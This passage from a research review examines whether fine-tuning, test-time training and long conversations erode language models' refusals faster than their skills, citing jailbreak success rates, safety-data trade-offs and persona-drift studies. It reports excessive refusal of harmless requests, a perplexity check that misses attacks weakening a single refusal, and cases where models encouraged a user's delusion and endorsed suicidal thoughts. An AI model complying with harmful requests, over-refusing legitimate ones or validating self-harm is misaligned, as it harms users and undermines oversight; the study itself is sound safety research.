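The averages also make the experimental comparison look clearer than it is. In the fairest test, which compares three models trained from the same 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, the reinforcement-learning model stayed safer than the two supervised models but also learned far less. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest only from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. The share of harmful answers on the largest set of harmful requests rose from 9.9% to 15.7% with reinforcement learning, and to 27.5% and 50.3% with supervised training.

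Better evidence for reinforcement learning comes from a smaller Qwen2.5 model. Its AIME score rose from 0.3% to 15.6%, while its harmful answers on the same set rose only from 26.1% to 28.2%. But this model had only been through pretraining, so it had no safety training to lose. A convincing test would start with a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, train it with reinforcement learning until it gained as much skill as the supervised models, and then measure its refusals again.

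### What safety examples achieve and cost

Developers can also mix examples of good behavior into the harmless data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding more examples made little further difference. The rate was 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

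Ruellan and Benavides-Prado got much stronger protection, but with a drawback. For every 5,000 task examples, they added 350 that paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 that paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. They tried two ways of training on these added examples. One taught the model to copy the supplied responses, and the other taught it to keep the probabilities that the original model had assigned to each token of those responses.

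The table gives averages over three task orders. The "harmful" columns show the share of harmful requests each model fulfilled, and the "mistaken" columns show the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it refused.

| Training | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, mistaken | Llama, harmful | Llama, mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
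| Tasks, copying safe responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks, matching the original model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks, with both methods | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Copying safe responses made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, but it then refused about two-thirds of these harmless requests. Matching the original model preserved its strengths but also most of its faults, so this method works well only if the original model was well behaved. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, so a company that checked only those scores would miss both the loss of safety and the excessive refusals.

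The proportions of harmless and harmful requests can be adjusted. In the two task orders where Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used equal numbers of each, Mistral's mistaken refusals fell by 11 to 15 points, while its harmful answers rose by 1 to 6. Choosing examples carefully may help more than adding many. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that a small set protects well if it contains clear refusals on a wide range of topics. However, *AsFT* (2025) found that two methods based on safety data worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful answers rose quickly outside it.

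Adding only one safety example for every ten task examples more than restored Mistral's refusals of harmful requests, so refusals are not hard to teach again. But someone had to supply those examples, as Yudkowsky's argument would predict. Mistral also refused many more harmless requests, so it seems to have become more cautious in general without becoming much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

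### Whether safety is lost faster than skill

In a 2024 study, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B on conversation summaries, database queries and school mathematics, without added protection. They measured task skill and safety in the same runs.

| Model and task | Task score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, summaries | 25.5 → 51.7 | 1.5% → 23.4% |
| Llama 2, database queries | 14.9 → 99.1 | 1.5% → 15.4% |
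| Llama 2, mathematics | 25.5 → 41.7 | 1.5% → 3.3% |
| Gemma, summaries | 36.0 → 51.5 | 1.8% → 2.0% |
| Gemma, database queries | 88.0 → 99.2 | 1.8% → 2.8% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 28.5 → 63.3 | 1.8% → 2.9% |

Llama's results for summaries and queries fit the erosion pattern, in which skill rises and safety falls. Gemma's results show a gain in skill with almost no loss of safety. Gemma gained more than twice as much skill in mathematics as Llama did, and its attack success rate rose by only about one point. So a model can learn a skill without losing much safety, even with ordinary training.

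But the models were being trained on these skills. It is harder to tell whether safety fades faster than skills that are also missing from the new data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado come closest to answering this, by measuring how much performance their models had lost on the first two tasks by the end of the third. The average loss was at most 2.3 points, while the attack success rate rose by 16.6 points for Mistral and 27.7 for Llama.

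This comparison is biased towards making values look much more fragile than skills. The models had learned the tasks recently, in the same series of training runs, whereas their safety training came earlier and used a different developer's methods. A point of summary quality and a point of attack success also don't measure the same amount of forgetting.

A more basic problem is that harmless data trains a model to comply, as well as leaving refusals unpractised. It contains thousands of examples of a model doing what someone asked and almost none of it declining. The fall in Llama's mistaken refusals supports this explanation. Over all six task orders, they dropped from 72.4% to 12.3%, a bigger change than the rise in harmful answers. Llama had become more likely to answer dangerous-sounding questions whether or not they were harmful, which was an improvement for the harmless ones.

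A fairer test would compare refusals with a useful habit that was learned in the same stage of post-training and that the fine-tuning data also discourages. One example is asking a question when a request is unclear, since training on thousands of direct answers would weaken that habit.

None of these studies ran that test. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats both kinds of loss as one problem but measures them in separate experiments, one fine-tuning a safety-trained model on Alpaca and the other fine-tuning a mathematics-trained model on code. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) likewise attributes the loss of safety after reasoning training to catastrophic forgetting. The evidence so far shows that refusals are easier to lose than recently learned tasks, but not that they are easier to lose than comparable skills. There is little evidence about other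 values, such as honesty.

### Why emergent misalignment is a different case

Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly weakens refusals even though the datasets have an innocent purpose. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow fault such as insecure code, is a different problem, though it can look like an extreme form of this one. Its training data contains something bad, and most of the effect disappears when the same code has an innocent purpose.

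A model that has lost its refusals also behaves differently from one with emergent misalignment. The first might help someone who asks how to commit fraud, while the second might suggest fraud to someone who only asked how to make some money. Forgetting explains the first failure well, but it can't easily explain the second, because forgetting to refuse wouldn't by itself lead a model to bring up fraud.

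Harmless training can even reduce this kind of misbehavior. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model trained on narrow harmful data described a picture so wrongly that an AI judge scored the answer 95 for misalignment. After further training on harmless examples, its description was still judgmental and stereotyped, but it scored 55. This is a single example, but code training similarly made some already weakened models safer.

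The two problems also call for different precautions. A company that checks its training data for insecure code or bad medical advice has some protection against emergent misalignment. The same check would find little wrong with a collection of good summaries, so the company would have to test the model's refusals after training to discover that they had weakened.

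## Updating the weights at the moment of use

The models in those experiments were fine-tuned before use. Test-time methods update the weights during use, and in test-time reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it has just generated. In March 2026, Khattar and colleagues measured how this affects both skill and safety in the same runs, which makes their study the most useful for judging whether the two diverge.

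### Practising mathematics by majority vote

Khattar and colleagues used five small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Each practised for 250 training steps on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. The team used the same reward as Zuo and colleagues, based on a vote among 64 responses. For a response *y*, it was:

*r*(*y*) = 1 if the final answer of *y* matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise

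The team tested the models on three collections of jailbreak prompts before and after training, and used an AI judge to classify which replies were harmful. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Attack success, JailbreakV-28k | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0% → 14.8% | 27% → 24% | 40% → 34% | 70% → 67% |
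| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0% → 37.7% | 22% → 21% | 36% → 38% | 76% → 77% |
| Llama-1B | 6.2% → 10.8% | 9% → 7% | 20% → 19% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-3B | 22.0% → 31.5% | 5% → 4% | 35% → 5% | 4% → 6% |
| Llama-8B | 6.5% → 14.0% | 1% → 1% | 4% → 4% | 90% → 92% |

All five models got better at mathematics. Fourteen of the fifteen attack success rates changed by six percentage points or less. The other, for Llama-3B on WildJailbreak, fell from 35% to 5%, a large improvement that the team does not explain.

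This is the "skill alone" pattern. Several of the rates started so low that safety had almost no room to improve, but Llama-8B's rate on the Artifacts prompts did not. Those prompts had been tuned to that model, and they worked 90% of the time before training and 92% afterwards, while the model's maths accuracy doubled. As Yudkowsky's argument would predict, practice did not fix a serious flaw.

Little changed because the training rewarded whichever number the model already gave most often, and maths problems gave it no occasion to refuse. Side effects were still possible, because the same weights produce the refusals. But the model was learning from its own writing, which Fraser and colleagues had found far less damaging than learning from other people's answers. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) similarly compares training methods on 15 aspects of alignment and finds the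 largest and fastest changes after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers caused much smaller changes.

### Why rewarding agreement amplifies what is already there

Training on a majority vote of a model's answers strengthens its most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that if the most common answer stays the same throughout training, and each round makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time. They also trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence in its own responses. Training changed whether the model got the problem right in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

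Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the size of the push. Take a question with two possible answers and a vote of three responses, and let *p* be the chance that the model gives the first answer. The average push towards that answer, measured on the logarithm of its odds, is proportional to:

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The push is zero when *p* is one half, positive above that and negative below it. At 0.7 it is 0.084, and at 0.3 it is −0.084. The same holds if the two answers are refusing and complying. The push also shrinks as *p* approaches 0 or 1. At 0.99 it is only about 0.01, so a model that almost always refuses should change very little.

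When a model is split almost evenly between two answers, chance can also decide the majority vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this case, where a particular sample happens to produce a different majority, from the case where the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model refuses a harmful request 55% of the time, about 18% of votes with 64 responses will have a harmful majority, and training on those votes will push the model toward harmful answers.

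### Harmful requests in the mix

A public service can't expect its users to send only maths problems. Khattar and colleagues therefore added six harmful requests to the practice set for every ten maths problems, and tested the models on other requests from the same collection.

Attack success fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. For Qwen-1.5B it fell from 22% to 10% on JailbreakV-28k and from 36% to 2% on WildJailbreak. But training the same model on the Artifacts requests raised its rate of harmful answers to them from 82% to 94%. The team calls the decreases safety amplification and the increase harmfulness amplification, and attributes both to the same reward.

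Two results don't fit simple amplification, which predicts that a high rate of harmful answers will rise. On the Artifacts requests, Qwen-0.5B's rate fell from 74% to zero, and Llama-8B's fell from 90% to 88%. The likely reason is that the software takes the last token of each response as its "answer", which favours refusals because they end in stock phrases.

Suppose 44 of 64 responses are harmful and 20 are refusals. If all the refusals end in the same word, and no ending appears in more than ten of the harmful responses, refusal wins the vote with less than a third of the responses. Training can therefore amplify a minority behavior if that behavior is uniform enough. In some preliminary runs, the team used a different rule that gave a blank label to every response without a number. Safety amplification became stronger, though not for every model and collection. So the direction of the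 change can depend on a parsing rule written without safety in mind.

Modest changes on WildJailbreak and Artifacts are hard to interpret because Llama-1B's scores before any training differ so much between experiments. It scores 20% on WildJailbreak and 0% on Artifacts in the maths-only comparison, but 6% and 18% in this one. The starting rates on JailbreakV-28k agree closely across the experiments, so results on that collection deserve more weight.

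### Harmless instructions in the mix

The most important result for ordinary use is that attack success on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models when 50 harmless instructions from UltraFeedback, a public collection, replaced the harmful requests.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Attack success | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0% → 14.4% | 27% → 38% | Erosion |
| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0% → 33.7% | 22% → 25% | Skill alone, or slight erosion |
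| Llama-1B | 6.2% → 6.2% | 9% → 22% | Safety loss with no gain in skill |
| Llama-3B | 22.0% → 16.9% | 4% → 20% | General damage |
| Llama-8B | 6.5% → 9.5% | 1% → 3% | Skill alone, or slight erosion |

Qwen-0.5B is the clearest case of erosion, because it kept nearly all its gain in mathematics while becoming more likely to give harmful answers. Llama-3B lost more safety, but it also got worse at the mathematics it was practising, so it isn't evidence that gaining skill erodes a model's values.

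Khattar and colleagues attribute the rise in attack success to a general increase in obedience, much like that of the fine-tuned models. But this reward measures whether a response ends like the others, not whether it follows the instruction, and two good replies to a request for a poem will seldom end alike. Perhaps any reward for a response that attempts the task makes the model more likely to attempt tasks. Researchers could test this by repeating the training with random rewards. If attack success rose just as much, agreement between responses would not be the cause.

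### The lost gains in mathematics

Mixing other requests into the practice set also made the models learn less mathematics. The team trained for 350 steps instead of 250 so that each model saw about as much mathematics as before, but all five still did worse than after practising on mathematics alone.

With harmful requests in the mix, Qwen-1.5B finished between 32.3% and 36.0%, depending on the collection, compared with 37.7% without them. Llama-3B finished between 18.1% and 21.7%, losing its whole gain and ending below its starting score of 22.0%. Llama-8B scored zero after practising with the Artifacts prompts. Small differences are less meaningful, because Llama-8B's reported score after maths-only practice is 14.0% in one comparison and 11.0% in another.

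Training seems to have gone wrong because the vote rewards stock responses, which agree with one another. In the training logs, Llama-8B began many of its solutions with almost the same words, whatever the problem, and Llama-1B often called a problem a classic and gave the answer as 0.

Ding offers a mechanism that could produce this. Because all the problems share one set of weights, a change that moves every answer in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number, is rewarded on every problem at once, unlike a change that helps with only one. In Ding's simple model with votes of three, a shared bias grows while the chance of either answer is between about 21% and 79%, and shrinks once the model is more certain. Refusals to different requests look much alike, so they could provide such a shared direction. Ding didn't test refusals, but the idea would explain why the Llama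 models, which are weak at mathematics, lost so much.

The number of problems also matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while accuracy collapsed with 512 or more. The mixed practice sets contained only about 130 prompts, so their size alone doesn't explain the losses. When Khattar and colleagues withheld the reward whenever the winning answer wasn't a number, Qwen-0.5B showed neither the extra refusals nor the loss in mathematics. Rewards on the added requests seem to have caused both, at least in that model.

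The mixed runs fit different patterns depending on the requests:

- Practising with JailbreakV-28k took Qwen-1.5B from 24.0% to 35.0% in mathematics and cut attack success from 22% to 10%, which is shared improvement in refusals.
- Practising with the Artifacts prompts took the same model to 36.0% but raised attack success from 82% to 94%, which is erosion.
- Llama-1B, practising with WildJailbreak, fell from 6.2% to 1.2% in mathematics while attack success fell from 6% to 1%.

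The last result fits none of the four patterns. A model that gives stock replies to everything will fulfil few harmful requests, so its apparent safety may be another effect of the damage. The two Qwen results are good evidence that the effect of adaptation depends on the data, since the model and reward were the same and only the requests differed.

These results are also evidence against the idea that learning in use corrects skills automatically. In the longer experiments by He and colleagues, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Skill improved steadily when the reward tracked success. On arithmetic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, a model of 1.7 billion weights trained on its own checks and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Neither study had a comparable check for which requests the models should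 refuse.

### Adapting to the prompt itself

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, studied a method that tunes the model to each prompt. The model takes between one and ten training steps that make the text of the prompt more probable, answers the prompt, and discards the new weights. Attackers who control the training text can do far more damage than ordinary use of the method does, and in many models can remove almost all refusals.

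The team gave seven models 50 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each, and counted an attack as successful if at least one answer was harmful. When they trained only a small add-on set of weights, the average attack success rate rose from 4% to 17%.

That average uses each model's worst result across all step counts. When every model takes the same number of steps, the average is about 13% after one step, 10% after two, 7% after five and 6% after ten. An operator would normally choose one setting for everyone, so these figures are a better guide to what users would experience.

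Counting the worst of ten answers also makes the effect look larger. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being harmful, about 18% of requests will produce at least one harmful answer in ten. The share of individual answers that were harmful rose from about 1% to 8%, again using each model's worst setting. That is still a real increase, and counting the worst answer makes sense for requests where one harmful answer is enough to do damage. But each model was tested on 50 requests, so a rise of two percentage points reflects a single request.

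The decline with further steps may reflect broken output as well as restored refusals. Antonelli and colleagues found that heavy training on one prompt can make a model repeat itself or write nonsense, and they counted these answers as safe. On a set of 48 requests for dangerous technical information, attack success for Qwen3-8B rose from 19% to 85% after one step, then fell to 21% after two and zero after five. The study didn't measure whether adaptation improved the models' work, so its results can't distinguish erosion from general damage.

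The models didn't all become more compliant in general. On another set of harmful requests, two training steps raised attack success for Llama3-8B from 0% to 24%. Its refusals of similar harmless requests fell from 30.0% to 10.2%, so it seems to have become more willing to answer anything. One step raised attack success for Qwen2.5-7B from 6% to 46%, but its refusals of the harmless requests also rose, from 2.4% to 6.8%.

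A more basic limitation is that each model trained on the text of a harmful request and then answered that same request. The experiment shows that the update can weaken a refusal, but not whether a model adapting to ordinary text, such as a bookkeeper's invoices, would also become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) compare updating a model on harmful conversations with updating it on harmless text. They tested four models in conversations where the user's requests became steadily more harmful. Each model updated a small add-on after every message and kept it until the conversation ended. The share of final requests that drew at least one harmful answer in ten was 16 to 31 percentage points higher than with frozen copies. When they kept the same conversations but trained the add-on on harmless instructions from Alpaca, the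 differences from the frozen copies were −11, 0, +1 and +9 points, an average close to zero.

Alpaca is the same collection that weakened safeguards in the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, which trained models on thousands of instructions together with their answers. The models here received only eleven small updates on instructions alone, so their training included no examples of compliance. The smaller amount of training could also explain the different result. Either way, the control suggests that the content of the text matters more than updating the weights in itself.

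### Larger models

On the main set of requests, attack success hardly changed for the two largest models that Antonelli and colleagues tested on their own computers. It went from 4% to at most 8% for Llama3-70B and never exceeded its starting rate of 2% for Qwen3-32B. They also ran the method through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, and no attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B or on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

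This is less reassuring than it sounds. The team reused training settings from smaller models for the largest ones, without tuning them. Its figures for the commercial service are for five and ten steps, by which point the rise in Qwen3-8B had mostly disappeared in the local tests too. However, the team reports that its attacks on the service also failed with fewer steps. On the 48 requests for dangerous technical information, attack success for Qwen3-32B did rise, from 10% to 25%, and stayed there after ten steps.

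Khattar and colleagues tested only models with at most eight billion weights. The models were weak at mathematics to begin with, and many were also poor at refusing harmful requests. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request should change much less under a majority vote, so the large swings in Qwen-0.5B don't predict how a leading model would change.

But strong refusals are not evidence of what would happen to other traits. If a capable model flattered its users in 60% of its replies, a vote that could distinguish flattering replies from others would tend to make flattery more common. Small models also can't show whether adaptation gives a system new aims, because they are too limited to pursue an unintended goal through a long task.

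### Checking an update before using it

Antonelli and colleagues propose that providers test each update with a private set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with the opening of a compliant answer. They use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. For each pair *i*, *D*ᵢ is the perplexity of the compliant opening before the update minus its perplexity afterwards. The provider then calculates:

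*d* = mean of the *D*ᵢ ÷ standard deviation of the *D*ᵢ

A high *d* means that compliant openings have become more likely fairly consistently across the set. The provider blocks the update if *d* exceeds the model's threshold, which was 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. In tests on four models, the check flagged every update that used deliberately harmful examples and at most 2% of harmless updates. Those tests didn't cover the method that trains on the prompt alone.

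The check works less well when an update weakens only one refusal. If the perplexity of one opening out of 100 drops and the rest stay the same, *d* is 0.1 however large the drop, because a larger drop increases the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

Feng and colleagues found this weakness in practice. Their attack conversations mainly weakened the refusal of the final request, and the check flagged none of the 73 that succeeded on Qwen3-8B. When they ran the check after each message instead of once at the end, it flagged 80% of the attacks and 81% of ordinary conversations. Screening the messages before training on them worked better and caught all 100 attacks before the final request. A provider would also need to know how many ordinary conversations the screening would interrupt.

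### Test-time updates that make answers safer

The same kind of adjustment can reduce harmful answers if the signal rewards safety. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, leave the model's weights alone and adjust the embeddings of the prompt, which are the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the prompt, and OpenAI's moderation tool scores the answer for 13 kinds of harm. The highest score counts.
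2. If that score is 0.1 or more, the method makes several copies of the embeddings with small random changes and scores the answers they produce.
3. It shifts the embeddings in the direction that seems to lower the score, while keeping them close to the original.
4. It repeats this up to ten times, and stops once the score is below 0.1.

The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the user's original words. On 2,000 harmful requests in disguised wording, the number of prompts with flagged answers fell from 218 to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and from 165 to zero for Qwen3-14B. It also fell to zero for two other models. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 with one billion weights, it fell only from 278 to 59.

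Other test-time defenses were less reliable. On 400 plainly worded harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B produced 17 flagged cases with no defense. A method that steers the model's internal activity raised the count to 22, and one that adds random noise to the embeddings raised it to 25. The method of Saglam and Kalogerias reduced the count to zero.

The same moderation tool guided the changes and scored the results, so some answers may have scored better without being equally safe to a human reader. On 210 harmless requests in unusual wording, the harm scores didn't rise, but a low harm score doesn't show that an answer is still useful. The adjustment took roughly 8 to 29 seconds for each prompt that needed it. There was no test of ordinary skill before and after the adjustment, so the results show safer answers but don't establish that skill improved along with safety.

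Saglam and Kalogerias say that their method "amplifies existing safety alignment" and can't fully replace it, which would explain the poor result for Gemma. The method also depends on a signal that people built for the purpose. That agrees with Soares's premise about where corrections to values come from, though for harmful text such a signal is already readily available. A tool that could score an agent's honesty about a firm's accounts would be much harder to build.

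Developers can also update a separate model instead of the assistant. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposes a guard model that screens prompts and updates a small set of its own weights when a prompt is unlike those it was trained on. The assistant's weights can then stay fixed, so a bad update may cause the guard to block the wrong prompts but can't erase the assistant's own refusals.

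## Long conversations and drift from the assistant character

A long conversation can change how a model behaves, because each reply depends on the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers. Persona drift is a model's movement away from its trained assistant character as a conversation gets longer. Ordinary conversations are a better guide to normal use than the prompts full of harmful examples used to find the power law.

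### Instructions that fade

Early work measured drift from written instructions. Operators usually begin each conversation with a system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. At each round they swapped in a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still obeyed the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B both drifted substantially within eight rounds. The Meta model also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it had never seen. For example, a chatbot told to speak French might start to sound joyful because its partner had been told to.

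Li and colleagues suggested that models drift because their attention to the system prompt declines. Attention determines how much weight each earlier word gets when the model chooses the next one. In a smaller model, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply at each new turn and stayed roughly level within a turn. If the growing text had only diluted the prompt, the share would have fallen smoothly. They call the explanation a hypothesis because they showed only that attention to the prompt and adherence to its instructions declined together. Artificially raising attention to the prompt helped the model follow its instructions.

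*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) studied dialogues of over 100 rounds with seven newer models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers told each model to play a fictional character, such as the vampire Lestat or the computer HAL 9000. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help with things like recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added test questions there to measure character, instruction-following and safety at the same lengths.

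As conversations grew longer, the models drifted from their assigned characters back to their default behavior, especially when users asked for ordinary help. They also refused more harmful requests. Gemma 3, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused. These models became safer in longer conversations because their trained character persisted while the one in the prompt weakened. Operators therefore have more reason to worry about long dialogues if their safety rules are only in the system prompt than if the model learned them in training.

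Instruction-following didn't improve in the same way. In the dialogues about ordinary tasks, the quality of answers to general instructions rose at first and then fell, even for models with no assigned character. Accuracy on precise constraints, such as using four different conjunctions, declined steadily. Refusals therefore grew stronger as a skill declined, which is the opposite of what we would expect if values were more fragile than skills. But the characters had made the models less safe to begin with, which left room for recovery, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary assistant becomes safer as a conversation goes on.

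### Finding the assistant inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes. The team found the direction that separates the assistant from other characters as follows:

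1. They told the model to play each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and to answer 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
2. An AI judge removed answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role.
3. They averaged the model's activity over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers for each role.
4. They did the same for the model answering as itself, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the result.

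This difference is called the Assistant Axis. A response's position on it measures how assistant-like the model's activity is. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant end, while roles such as ghost and bard lie far from it.

The team also searched for the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the assistant's answers. In all three models, this was close to the Assistant Axis. Pushing the models' activity away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim other identities, such as an economist born in São Paulo. Models that had only been pretrained described themselves more often as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, when the team pushed them towards the assistant end. Post-training therefore seems to have built the assistant partly from characters the model had learned in pretraining.

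### Drift that follows the subject

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They drifted most when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed them to describe their own experience, or asked for writing in a particular voice. They stayed in character when users asked technical or how-to questions or requested edits.

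Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the most recent user message, although the drift looks like a gradual build-up on a graph of average position against turn number. The latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. If each emotional message pushed the model one step further from wherever it was, the message should have predicted that movement better.

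This is good evidence that drift depends on the subject, but it doesn't rule out that some drift also accumulates over the conversation. Messages about grief mostly come from conversations that have been about grief all along, so such a message could predict a low position even if earlier turns helped cause it. A cleaner test would be to send the same message after a short conversation and after a long one.

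In one case study, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, which moved its activity far from the assistant end, and it answered a series of unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's activity returned to the normal range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts. So ordinary questions can reverse drift, which simple accumulation can't explain. But Qwen seldom gives harmful answers when it has no role to play, so the low refusal rate suggests that the earlier conversation still had some influence.

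Drift can also be gradual because the user's messages change gradually. A user who becomes a little more desperate with each message could draw a model further from the assistant character at each turn, even if the model responded only to the latest message.

### Harmful answers and limits on activity

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's distance from the assistant character affects safety by giving it a role and an unrelated question, then asking a harmful question. The correlation between the model's position after the first turn and its rate of harmful answers on the second was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Harmful answers were more likely further away, but their rate also depended on the character. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing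 an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

The team also tested a way of holding models in character, called activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the axis, τ, and corrects the model's activity *h* whenever it falls below that:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

*v* is the axis, scaled to length one, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it. If τ is 10 and the position is 12, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the formula adds 3 along the axis, which raises the position to 10.

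In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that combined a role with a harmful question. Anthropic, which took part in the research, gives the figure as roughly 50% in its summary. Overall performance did not fall on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Developers therefore seem able to strengthen the assistant character without losing these skills.

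The protection was far from complete. Without capping, such prompts drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would leave rates of about 26% to 35%. The team chose the layers and the minimum position using the same tests it reported, so the result may look better than it would on other tests.

The evidence that capping helps in long conversations consists of case studies. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious, and Qwen encouraged the delusion even after the user mentioned worried relatives. In another, Llama presented itself as a distressed user's companion and eventually endorsed the user's suicidal thoughts. When the team replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen was more measured, and Llama recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. The uncapped models' failures were serious, but a few chosen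 cases can't show how common such failures are. None of the three models tested was a leading model, and none used extended reasoning.

### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real work sessions, mostly in software engineering, from users of the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. An AI judge scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3.

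In a test of 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, 17 had a score after the real session that differed from their score after filler by at least 0.30. A typical change was from denying any preferences to naming Python as a favorite. The drift didn't grow with the length of the session. Across the 57 sessions, it was already present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly after that. Compaction, in which the software condenses a context that is too full, made almost no difference.

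Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had similar effects, so the change seems to be a response to real coding work in general. Its size is uncertain, because the five AI judges who scored the wider collection disagreed on whether the average shift was towards or away from the assistant character, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. Measures that needed no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases, showed a change in style. The models still identified themselves as AI systems, and naming a favorite language is harmless, so this kind of drift is little evidence about their values.

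The gap persists in some newer models. In tests added in September 2026, it was 1.20 points for Anthropic's Opus 5 and close to zero for OpenAI's GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in between.

Ding and colleagues brought the scores close to the maximum with a reminder of about 78 tokens. However, the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, which almost gives away the answer to a question about its favorite language. On other tasks that required a strict output format, a placebo message that didn't mention the model's identity worked just as well.

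The effect of session history on skill depended on the task. When a model continued the work it had been doing, the history helped it fill in the next tool command more accurately, apparently because the context contained the right file names and error messages. In plain chat, the same history made some models ignore an instruction to write a single command with no introduction, and made others write much longer answers, though newer models often kept to strict formats.

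### Beliefs that change with talking and reading

A change in a model's judgments matters more than a change in its tone. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, had them debate another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions or read a long text about politics, and then asked again. They also tested behavior by giving models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. The table shows how often the models' stated positions and behavior changed.

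| Model | Stated belief, debate | Behavior, debate | Stated belief, reading | Behavior, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

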